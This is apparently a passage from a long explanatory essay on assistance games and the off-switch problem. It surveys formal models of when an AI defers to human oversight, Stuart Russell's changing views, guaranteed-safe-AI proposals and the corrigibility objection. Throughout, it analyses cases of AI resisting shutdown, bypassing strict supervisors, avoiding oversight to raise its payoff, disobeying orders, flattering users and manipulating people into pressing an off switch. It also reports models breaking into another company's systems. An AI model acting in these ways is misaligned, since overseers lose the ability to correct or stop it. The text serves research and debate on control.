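$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 10 - 0.4\,\varepsilon\cdot 10 = 6 - 10\varepsilon.$$

Acting still yields 2, so deferring is better only if ε is below 0.4. If the assistant's probability that the flight is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10ε, so ε must be below 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an assistant that leans towards acting should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than its own probability of being wrong, so a more confident assistant should defer only to a human who makes fewer errors.

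The limit also depends on the stakes. If a bad flight were worth −500 instead of −10, the assistant with 99% confidence would expect 4.9 from acting and 9.9 − 14.9ε from deferring, so it should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule a person. Their example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. But the 99% in the calculation is the assistant's own estimate, and a wrongly confident assistant will ignore a competent adult for the same reason.

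A fixed error rate is a crude model, since people usually take more care when more is at stake. "The Off-Switch Game" instead uses a Boltzmann-rational human and assumes that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from deferring is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, and its slope, π′(U), measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her decisions depending on U, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second is the loss from deferring if she overruled the assistant at random. If the human is perfectly rational and U has a mean of 1, the gain from deferring is about 0.08 when σ is 1 and about 0.40 when σ is 2.

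Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the effect of making a machine too uncertain by simulating an assistant that receives a noisy signal of a customer's preference and assumes that the signal is noisier than it is. The assistant had a stronger incentive to defer, but it was less useful because it ignored good evidence about which action to propose. It was most useful to the customer when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which suggests that the problem would be worse in complicated jobs.

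Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the normal distribution and the Boltzmann-rational human. They showed that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the assistant's choice depends on just five numbers. These are the probability p that the action is good, its average gain g when good, its average loss l when bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in the good and bad cases. Deferring is better than acting when

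$$(1-p)\,r_-\,l \;>\; p\,(1-r_+)\,g,$$

that is, when the harm she prevents exceeds the good she blocks by mistake. (The paper misprints its version of this condition, but the correct one follows from the expected values in its proof.)

Under this condition, the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. The assistant that is 99% confident, with a gain or loss of 10, expects 9.8 from acting. A lenient supervisor who never blocks a good flight but misses half the bad ones raises this to 9.85, so the assistant should defer to her. A strict supervisor who catches every bad flight but also blocks 2% of the good ones lowers it to about 9.70. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the strict supervisor, unless it expects the loss from a bad flight to be at least about twice the gain from a good one.

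### Orders and disobedience

An off switch gives the human a single yes-or-no decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that receives a long series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. In each round, the human orders one of a new set of options, and the assistant then chooses an option from that set. An option's reward is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ. The human knows θ but makes Boltzmann-rational errors, and the assistant gradually infers θ from her orders.

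Milli and colleagues defined obedience as the probability that the assistant follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns on average over always following orders. They proved that the optimal assistant averages θ over its belief and picks the best option for that average. This assistant never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational.

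The assistant can earn this extra reward only by disobeying, so a designer who insists on full obedience gives it up. As the assistant becomes sure of θ, it comes to follow an order only when the order is optimal. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such an assistant, although it learns more slowly from their noisier orders.

All of this assumes that the assistant has the right model of its owner. After forty mornings of ordinary coffee, it might treat her request for decaf as a slip and bring ordinary coffee anyway. If it was a slip, she is better off. But if her doctor has told her to cut down on caffeine, and the assistant's model leaves out health, the assistant is wrong and may stay wrong even when she asks for decaf again.

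In some cases no number of orders would be enough. Milli and colleagues give an example with three options whose two features have the values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle option the single best. If these were delivery routes differing in speed and smoothness, the owner might order the middle route because it avoids a school. An assistant with no feature for schools would never take that route, however often she repeated the order.

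Milli and colleagues found that an assistant is less obedient than it should be when its model of what its owner cares about is missing features, and that the owner may be better off with a machine that always obeys. Extra, irrelevant features make the assistant more obedient than necessary, but it still does better than one that always obeys. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

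How the assistant estimates θ also matters. A maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the observed orders most probable, without using a prior. An assistant that uses this estimate, with a generous cap on the size of the weights, obeys the first order it receives whenever some θ would make that order the best. The optimal Bayesian assistant may disobey even the first order if its prior is unfavourable enough. Misjudging how error-prone the human is does not change the maximum-likelihood assistant's behaviour, because the error rescales all the estimated weights together and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

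The optimal policy under a correct model is therefore less robust when the model is wrong. Since a maximum-likelihood assistant should nearly always obey the first order, Milli and colleagues proposed treating early disobedience as a warning that the assistant's model is missing features. They concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should choose approximations that err on the side of obedience.

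### A written reward as evidence

Designers can also leave out a feature when they write a reward by hand. A machine normally treats the written reward as a complete definition of what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the machine treat it as evidence instead. The designer chose the reward because it produced good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so it may provide little evidence of what she wants in others.

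Let w̃ be the weights that she wrote down, w a candidate for the weights she really has in mind, and M̃ the training environment. A machine that pursues w̃ in M̃ collects certain average feature totals, φ̃. The model assumes that she is more likely to write down a reward if the resulting behaviour is good by her true standard:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi).$$

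The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the machine's belief about the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The divisor Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so a written reward is strong evidence for w only if it does better under w than most of the alternatives would have.

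Suppose one feature counts squares of lava, and the training environment has no lava. The total for that feature is then zero for every reward she could have written, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor the divisor. If the prior treats the weight on lava as independent of the other weights, reading her reward doesn't change the machine's belief about lava, even if she wrote zero for it.

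A machine that maximises expected reward under this belief treats lava according to its average weight, and drives straight across if the average is zero. To make the machine more cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it sample possible weights from its belief and plan for the worst of them. If the samples for lava are +5, 0 and −5, it treats lava as −5 and goes round. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which weights are worst without changing what anyone wants. The best reference point in their tests was the average of the features seen in training.

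The experiments used a grid called Lavaland, in which a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the easier versions, the robot received a label for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it had no lava detector and saw only fifty numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The researchers obtained a reward either by fitting a formula directly to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or by training a classifier and assigning a reward to each category.

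The robot that used inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than the one that maximised the written reward. It could avoid lava even without a label for it, because the fifty numbers describing lava were unlike any in training and some of the sampled rewards heavily penalised them. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed about lava. The robot that maximised the written reward relied on one sensor and could go to a false target, while the one that used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

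These results come from small simulated worlds, and the researchers generated the faulty rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that a robot designed to avoid everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw each square only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wants. The divisor also takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. The researchers approximated it by sampling a limited number of rewards, or by treating the written reward as a set of imaginary demonstrations and applying IRL.

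Two follow-up papers made the approach more flexible. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one belief about the true reward, assuming that each was an independent attempt to express it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the written reward as a weighted sum but allows the true reward to take other forms, provided that the machine has a prior over them and can approximate the resulting belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such a belief to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next.

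### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Asking is most useful when the person knows enough to answer. In the original off-switch game, the human has all the assistant's information and also knows her own preferences. In practice, a capable assistant may have read thousands of lines of code that she will never look at. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives both players private information but keeps the other favourable assumptions: the players share a payoff, the human is perfectly rational, and asking her does not reduce the payoff.

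In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code has these payoffs:

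| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which is worth +1 on average, and asks only about modern code. She then knows from the question that the code is modern and agrees only on version 2.0, which is worth 2.5 on average. The expected payoff is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, even though it is uncertain and there is no penalty for asking.

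The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her which code it has. She can then approve exactly the code that will work, so the expected payoff rises to 2 and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it. The original theorem is a special case of this result. Conversely, if the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, never deferring is optimal.

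Between these extremes, changes that might be expected to make the assistant defer more can make it defer less. In another version of the example, there are three possible operating systems, and the human can see only the first digit of her version number. The best assistant then always defers, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the best assistant now runs one type of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In some games, adding one message to those the assistant can send changes the best assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

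These policies maximise the human's payoff, so if the payoff function is right, she is better off when the assistant doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues reply that the function may leave out some of what people care about, in which case an assistant that avoids oversight to increase the payoff is worrying. Their examples refute the claim that uncertainty and a rational human are always enough to make an assistant defer, but they don't know how common these games are in practice.

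### Learned uncertainty and the cost of asking

The original game also does not specify where the assistant's uncertainty comes from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which the human tells the assistant some of her preferences, for example that she prefers one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The assistant uses these comparisons to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain that estimate is at each point. It then decides whether to cook a new recipe, cook her usual one, or propose the new recipe and wait for her answer.

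Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility, and for leaving out the learning of preferences. In their own model, the human is rational within limits and may, for example, be unable to tell two similar recipes apart. They reach much the same conclusion as the original paper, that the assistant always defers to a rational human but defers to an error-prone one only if it is uncertain, and even then not always. This largely holds when the human has several goals that she cannot rank against each other, although some of the assistant's choices then cannot be compared.

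If communication carries a penalty, an assistant that is certain will never defer, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain one should ask only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. In the flight example, asking a perfectly rational human is worth 4 to an assistant with 60% confidence but only 0.1 to one with 99% confidence, so even a very small penalty would stop the more confident assistant from asking.

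In 1,000 simulations, different assistants learned from thirty noisy comparisons sent by the human. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty, using methods of varying accuracy, sometimes deferred and differed little from one another. Benavoli and colleagues treat the single estimate as equivalent to an ordinary neural network, and advise against building assistants on models that don't measure their own uncertainty.

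The theory already implied the simulation's result, because an assistant that is sure of its estimate gains nothing by asking someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also count any assistant that doesn't defer as having disabled its off switch, which seems too strong a description of a robot that cooks risotto without asking. They assume that both sides know the assistant's prior, and admit that this is unlikely in real applications.

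In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) replaced the fixed belief about human preferences with learning from experience over many steps. They started with a trained agent, left its behaviour unchanged, and added a layer that decides when to ask. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can change the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee.

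Their main theorem applies to Markov potential games, in which the two players' incentives have a common part:

$$V^{AI} = \Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H) + U^{AI}(\pi_H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H) + U^{H}(\pi_{AI}).$$

Each player's value (V) is the sum of the shared potential (Φ) and a second term. The agent's second term doesn't depend on its own policy (π), so when the agent changes that policy, its value rises only if Φ rises. The human's value then rises by the same amount, apart from any change in her second term, which does depend on the agent's policy. Overman and Bayati add the assumption that asking is a burden, and prove that if the agent gains by acting alone more often, the human cannot be worse off. They also prove that when both players receive the same reward, with penalties for safety violations and for oversight, some safe pair of policies uses the least oversight possible.

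In their grid experiment, the agent's original route crossed lava that the researchers had added after training. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the simulated human learned to oversee there, and together they completed the task without a violation. The larger experiment used simulated office and household tools, where a mistake might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the human, and training reduced safety violations. No people took part, so it is unknown whether real overseers would learn to coordinate this way.

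Overman and Bayati instruct designers to set the costs and penalties so that the theorems' conditions hold. This is more practical than requiring a machine to maintain a perfect belief about its owner's wishes, and it accounts for the time and effort that oversight takes. But the agent asks because the designer has made asking worthwhile, rather than because it doesn't know what the human wants, as in the off-switch game. Someone also still has to specify what counts as a safety violation, and assistance games were meant to reduce the need for such specification.

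## The proponents' case and how they have restated it since 2019

Stuart Russell brought assistance games to general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He told Quanta Magazine that the idea behind it came to him in 2014 on the Paris metro, where he was learning his part for a choir rehearsal by listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience", which left the question of how a machine would ever know what that was. The book answers with three principles:

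1. The machine has only one objective, to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

The first principle rules out goals of the machine's own, including survival. The second gives the machine a reason to ask questions and to leave its off switch alone. The third lets its uncertainty shrink as it gathers evidence from what people do, including what they say.

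### A mistake in the definition of AI

Russell meant the principles as a correction to the whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay from the early 2020s, he calls the usual approach the "standard model", in which people supply an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Route planning, reinforcement learning, control theory and statistics all follow this model. Russell traces the mistake to how AI researchers defined intelligence. People count as intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines. He argues that machines aren't entitled to objectives of their own, so researchers should have judged them by how well their actions achieve human objectives.

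If Russell is right, the mistake does more harm as machines improve. A slide on social media in his September 2020 lecture reads "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" The reasoning is that a better system is better at achieving the wrong thing. In an assistance game, a better system should also be better at working out what people want. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell described his work of the previous decade as a search for a mathematical problem whose solution people would welcome however well a machine solved it.

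Russell also asks why nobody corrected the mistake earlier. In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world, but they mostly went on assuming that it knows the objective. They did this even for problems such as recommending medical treatment, where patients, relatives, doctors and insurers want different things. Averaging over the possible objectives, as the assistant did with the office supplies, works only if no more evidence will arrive. Russell therefore considers the main difference between the two models to be the information about preferences that the machine receives from people while it is running.

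The new model includes the old one as a special case, since a designer who knows the right objective can give the machine a prior that assigns it probability 1. But instead of a reward, the designer now has to correctly specify a prior over rewards and a rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and the machine will treat that rule as fixed. Someone can accept everything Russell says about fixed objectives and still doubt that this rule is easier to get right than a reward.

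### What "provably beneficial" has to assume

Russell (2017) used the phrase "provably beneficial" before the book appeared, in his January slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, to describe his joint work with Hadfield-Menell, Milli and others. By September 2020 he was defining a beneficial machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives, and a provably beneficial one as a machine that solves a formally defined assistance game. Such a proof concerns expected results, so it doesn't guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

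According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an assistant that solves the game has non-negative value to the human "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. The reason is easy to see if the assistant can always do nothing, and if doing nothing leaves her where she would have been without it. Let π* be the assistant's best policy and π₀ the policy of doing nothing. Then

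$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_0}[V(\pi^*;\theta)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_0}[V(\pi_0;\theta)],$$

because π₀ was one of the policies it could have chosen.

Suppose an assistant is pouring coffee for a guest and must decide, without asking, whether to add milk. Milk is worth +1 to most guests and −10 to a guest with an allergy. If the prior gives allergies a probability of 5%, adding milk is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the assistant adds it. Even if the prior is exactly right, one guest in twenty will be ill. If 20% of guests have the allergy, the prior is biased, and adding milk is actually worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. If the prior gives allergies zero probability, an allergic guest's true reward lies outside its support (the set of rewards the assistant considers possible), and no evidence can make the assistant consider it.

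The proof also requires the assistant to have a correct model of how people's actions depend on their preferences. Without one, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusions from good evidence. It must also predict the effects of its own actions and find a policy close to the best one. Finally, the finished software must pursue the objective written into the game, and no theorem about the game can establish that a trained neural network does so.

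In his essay, Russell left several of the hardest questions open. One is how a machine should weigh the preferences of different people, including evil people and those who mainly want more than their neighbours have. Another is how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The first problem arises in any assistance game with more than one person, and the second in any game where a person's preferences change.

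### From the textbook to the regulators

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2020) presents the argument to students, explaining that a machine may be uncertain of the true objective and covering assistance games in its treatment of decisions involving several agents. More than 1,500 universities use the textbook, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026). In *TI pioneer* (2026), an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell said that when he wrote the first edition he had not noticed what he now calls the standard model, even though the book already contained the example of the badly rewarded vacuum cleaner. He added that the 2020 edition explained how to build and train transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and printed some of GPT-2's output, but that nobody at the time expected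 the claims in such text to be true.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, conceded that the standard model had been increasingly successful, but predicted that it would become less and less tenable in the real world. CHAI's May 2022 report says the centre's researchers had shown formally that many problems studied by other safety groups fit within the assistance-game framework. It also lists extensions of the framework to people who are unsure of their own preferences and to people who give noisy, partial rewards, as well as the first assistance games played with real humans. That year Russell argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, over whether uncertainty makes a machine correctable.

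In these years Russell expected the technical work to come first and the law to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he imagined that researchers would complete the theory, use it to build useful assistants and household robots, and then agree on "design templates" that would show policymakers what to regulate. He expected economic incentives to help, because one company's failure could damage a whole industry. He was much less confident about enforcement, given how badly the world had done at containing malware.

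### Hadfield-Menell's narrower claim

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the 2016 papers, claimed less for the same models. His doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares incentives to a programming language. Writing out a robot's behaviour directly is too hard, so the designer writes down a reward or a set of labelled examples, and a learning algorithm turns this into behaviour much as a compiler turns code into a working program. But the written incentive usually leaves something out. The thesis gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete incentive leads to arbitrarily large losses, because the things people care about compete for the same resources.

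For example, suppose a news feed has 10 units of effort to divide between being engaging (e) and being accurate (a), and its value to the reader is ln e + ln a. The company measures only e. As the system raises e from 2 to 5, the value to the reader rises from 2.77 to 3.22. When e reaches 9, the value has fallen to 2.20. At 9.9 it is slightly below zero, and it falls without limit as a approaches zero. Early gains are therefore poor evidence that a measure is safe to optimise. According to the thesis, a designer can in theory avoid the collapse by limiting the system's impact on the world or by having people keep revising the incentive while the system runs.

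The thesis also shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the human's strategy. In one game, an assistant chooses among slot machines for a person who is still finding out which one she likes best. If she uses her choices purely as a code to tell the assistant what she has seen, the pair can learn as well as possible. But if the assistant interprets her choices using a different code, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

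In June 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He did not claim that building one with the technology of the day would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because Bayesian inference methods were not good enough to track the necessary uncertainty in a system capable enough to be dangerous. He thought the theory's main long-term use was to show researchers where to work, above all on estimating uncertainty about what people want. He saw more immediate uses in products such as Facebook's feed, where a company might express a richer goal than clicks. He said the 2016 game was only the simplest case, and that the real one has many people, rewards that change over time and a great deal of partial information.

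Part of his thesis draws on work with Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, about incomplete contracts. No contract covers every event, so the parties rely on courts, custom and renegotiation to fill the gaps. A written reward has gaps too, but a machine that only maximises it has no equivalent of a court to consult. The thesis adds that even a good definition of "engagement" would leave open who should write it and how to get companies to adopt it. On this view, institutions help determine what a machine's goal means, whereas in Russell's essay they come in later, to enforce a design that researchers have already worked out.

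### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 Russell signed a proposal for a different kind of proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with seventeen authors, calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a delivery drone, the specification might forbid falling on a pedestrian, and the world model would cover wind, batteries and motors. The verifier might certify that the chance of such an accident is below one in a million per flight.

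Dalrymple and colleagues list Russell's work among the central examples of their approach, but this proof differs from one about an assistance game. A theorem about an assistance game describes the best policy for an idealised player and compares averages over possible human preferences. A guaranteed-safety certificate describes a particular system and sets a limit on how often something forbidden happens:

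$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}(\text{the system violates } \varphi) \le \varepsilon,$$

where M is the world model and φ the specification. The drone's certificate doesn't depend on what its owner wants, and it would hold for a drone that never delivered anything.

The certificate is only as reliable as the world model M. If there is a 1% chance that M leaves out something important, such as birds, the overall chance of an accident could be slightly above 1%, however small ε is. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. This is difficult for a drone, and nobody knows how to do it for a general-purpose system that talks to millions of people.

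Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal, a problem that assistance games leave aside. Their proposal has a clear advantage here, because a certificate about the finished system's behaviour would cover such failures regardless of how the behaviour came about. But the proposal also brings back the written specification that Russell had said people can't get right. The two positions are compatible if the specification only lists things that must not happen, since a short list of prohibitions can be useful even though a short list of goals is dangerous. The paper also allows a probability distribution over specifications, which a system could learn, so the proposal could still include something like an assistant's belief about θ.

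Russell combined the two approaches in his talk that July. He still argued that people would welcome the solution to an assistance game, and said he thought this could be proved "under certain assumptions". But he said assistance games were some distance from replacing ChatGPT or Gemini, and he spent much of the talk on other methods. One was proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a computer runs software only if it comes with a proof that it has the required properties. He wanted chips to check the proofs, so that unsafe systems wouldn't run even for people who ignored the law.

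### What Russell says about chatbots

Russell also had to add a second diagnosis for language models, because their developers first train them to imitate people, without an explicit goal. In the 2024 talk he argued that this was worse. People write in pursuit of goals, and the simplest way for a network to imitate their text may be to acquire similar goals. The network would then pursue those goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. His example was a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, a goal that is normal for a human but deviant for a machine.

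By February 2026 Russell's main example was survival. *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, Sinha's interview with him for the Indian Express, quotes him as saying that AI systems acquire human-like objectives "not to further the objectives of human beings but for themselves". The robot that wants coffee for itself has the same flaw. In 2016 that flaw looked easy to fix because the designer could choose whose reward the robot maximised, but the developer of a language model cannot make that choice by changing a line of code. Russell's argument gives a reason to expect goals of this kind, though a network might instead learn to write like people with many different goals without adopting any of them. Only tests on real models can show which happens.

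His complaint about flattery concerns a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people like. According to the editors' Estonian summary of the ERR interview, he said this makes chatbots tell users what they expect to hear, even when it is false. According to the same summary, a system could avoid this if it were never completely certain of its objective and acted in the interests of all humanity, not just one user.

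If a woman asks whether her business plan is any good, a system trained for approval has a reason to praise it. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what she really wants, so it treats her approval only as evidence of that. But people often approve of praise they haven't earned. If the assistant assumes that her approval always reflects her real interests, it will flatter her for the same reason as the system trained for approval. The assistant therefore needs an accurate model of the person as well as uncertainty about the goal.

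In October 2026 Russell said he regretted the term "value alignment", which he had first used in 2014. The interview appeared in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, soon after OpenAI scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because tests had shown deception and other misalignment. InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("It is impossible to fully align AI with human interests", 2026), quotes him as saying that building machines that know exactly what people want is unattainable. This restates the second principle of 2019, though it can sound like giving up. Because a machine can't know exactly what people want, it should never act as if it does.

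### Why the argument moved to regulation

Russell's diagnosis stayed much the same, but he became less hopeful about the industry. He had expected economic incentives to push companies towards rigorous standards. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* (2026), an account of a podcast conversation with Russell, describes the heads of AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each keeps racing because the others do, although several privately believe that a catastrophe is a real possibility. One of them told Russell that government wouldn't step in until there had been a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case.

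In 2024 Russell thought language models might be a detour on the way to general AI and that many basic concepts were missing. By late 2026, Mint reported, he was saying general AI was one to four years away. Assistance games would probably not be ready by then, and he had come to think that government had to act first.

He wants governments to set "red lines", which the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) describes as specific boundaries that AI systems must not cross. In September 2025 he supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits. His usual examples are systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or tell terrorists how to make biological weapons. In the 2024 talk he explained that "safe" is too vague to prove, whereas these acts are obviously unsafe and fairly easy to define. The developer would have to show in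 advance that its system won't commit them.

He has been less consistent about what would count as showing it. In 2024 he said that a properly built system wouldn't need any testing. In February 2026 he asked for "solid, absolute, scientifically convincing evidence", and by that autumn he was comparing AI to aeroplanes, which regulators certify after long trials. InternetUA reports that he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI down and called for certification instead. His own remarks to NDTV on 16 September were more favourable. He compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. But he said that the proposal, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, really asked for a barrier that only demonstrably safe systems could pass, and that it was right to do so.

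The standard matters because current systems would fail the stricter versions. Russell told Sinha that, since nobody understands how these systems work, the only thing anyone could prove is that they are not safe. He accepts that a strict rule would therefore amount to a ban on the current technology, but said the moratorium could be very short if someone found a safe design. When companies complain that they can't comply, he answers that they chose a technology about which nobody can make confident statements. In the 2024 talk he compared them to an aviation industry that bred larger and larger birds and, when the regulator asked for proof that the birds wouldn't eat the passengers, lobbied Congress to remove the safety rules.

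Some alignment researchers had always thought assistance games less promising than Russell claimed, and a sceptic could see the move to regulation as a retreat from a method that didn't deliver. Others think language models made much of the original problem obsolete. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes a 2019 debate among Russell and other leading researchers about whether AI could ever understand human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his job in AI safety, told Transformer that models trained on human text now understand those values "fairly innately". In January 2026 David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed-safety paper, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

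Amodei, whom Transformer also cites, agrees with Russell that models inherit human-like motivations from their training text. But Anthropic treats this as something to build on, because a model has to understand words like "harmless" before it can follow written principles. Russell worries about what a model does with that understanding, and he had better evidence for this worry later in the year than in January. Speaking to NDTV, he cited OpenAI's loss of control over AI systems that broke into another company, Hugging Face. His red lines would forbid such break-ins.

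Russell's proposals now rely less on the machine's willingness to be switched off. In an assistance game, the assistant leaves the switch alone because doing so serves its objective. According to ERR's summary, he now wants a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model can't break, and a safety lock built into the chips. These measures don't depend on the machine's objective, so they could restrain systems that aren't based on assistance games. A law based on red lines wouldn't require anyone to build an assistance game either, and a flattering chatbot could comply with it without learning what its user wanted.

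## The objection that uncertainty does not make a machine correctable

Critics of assistance games mostly accept the off-switch theorem. They object that people most need to stop a machine when its designers have made a mistake, and that some mistakes remove the machine's reason to defer.

The objection predates the theorem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents ordinarily have reasons to resist one. Three of the paper's four writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On their definition, a corrigible system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them.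 It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The assistant in an assistance game accepts a correction if it expects the correction to raise the human's reward. A corrigible system accepts whatever its creators regard as a correction, even if they can't convince the system that it needs one. The difference matters mostly when the design is wrong, which is also when people most need the off switch. The machine's expectations about the human's reward may then be wrong too, so its cooperation should not depend on them.

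Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected the idea of making a machine uncertain about its objective. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and assume that they can always express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The machine is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, which gives it a reason to find out but no reason to let anyone stop it from drugging people.

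Rewarding a machine for shutting down didn't work either. If it expects a reward of 10 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward for shutting down is 15 instead, the machine gains by frightening people into pressing the button. The off-switch game seemed to avoid this dilemma because it has no separate reward for shutting down.

### A plus sign in place of a minus

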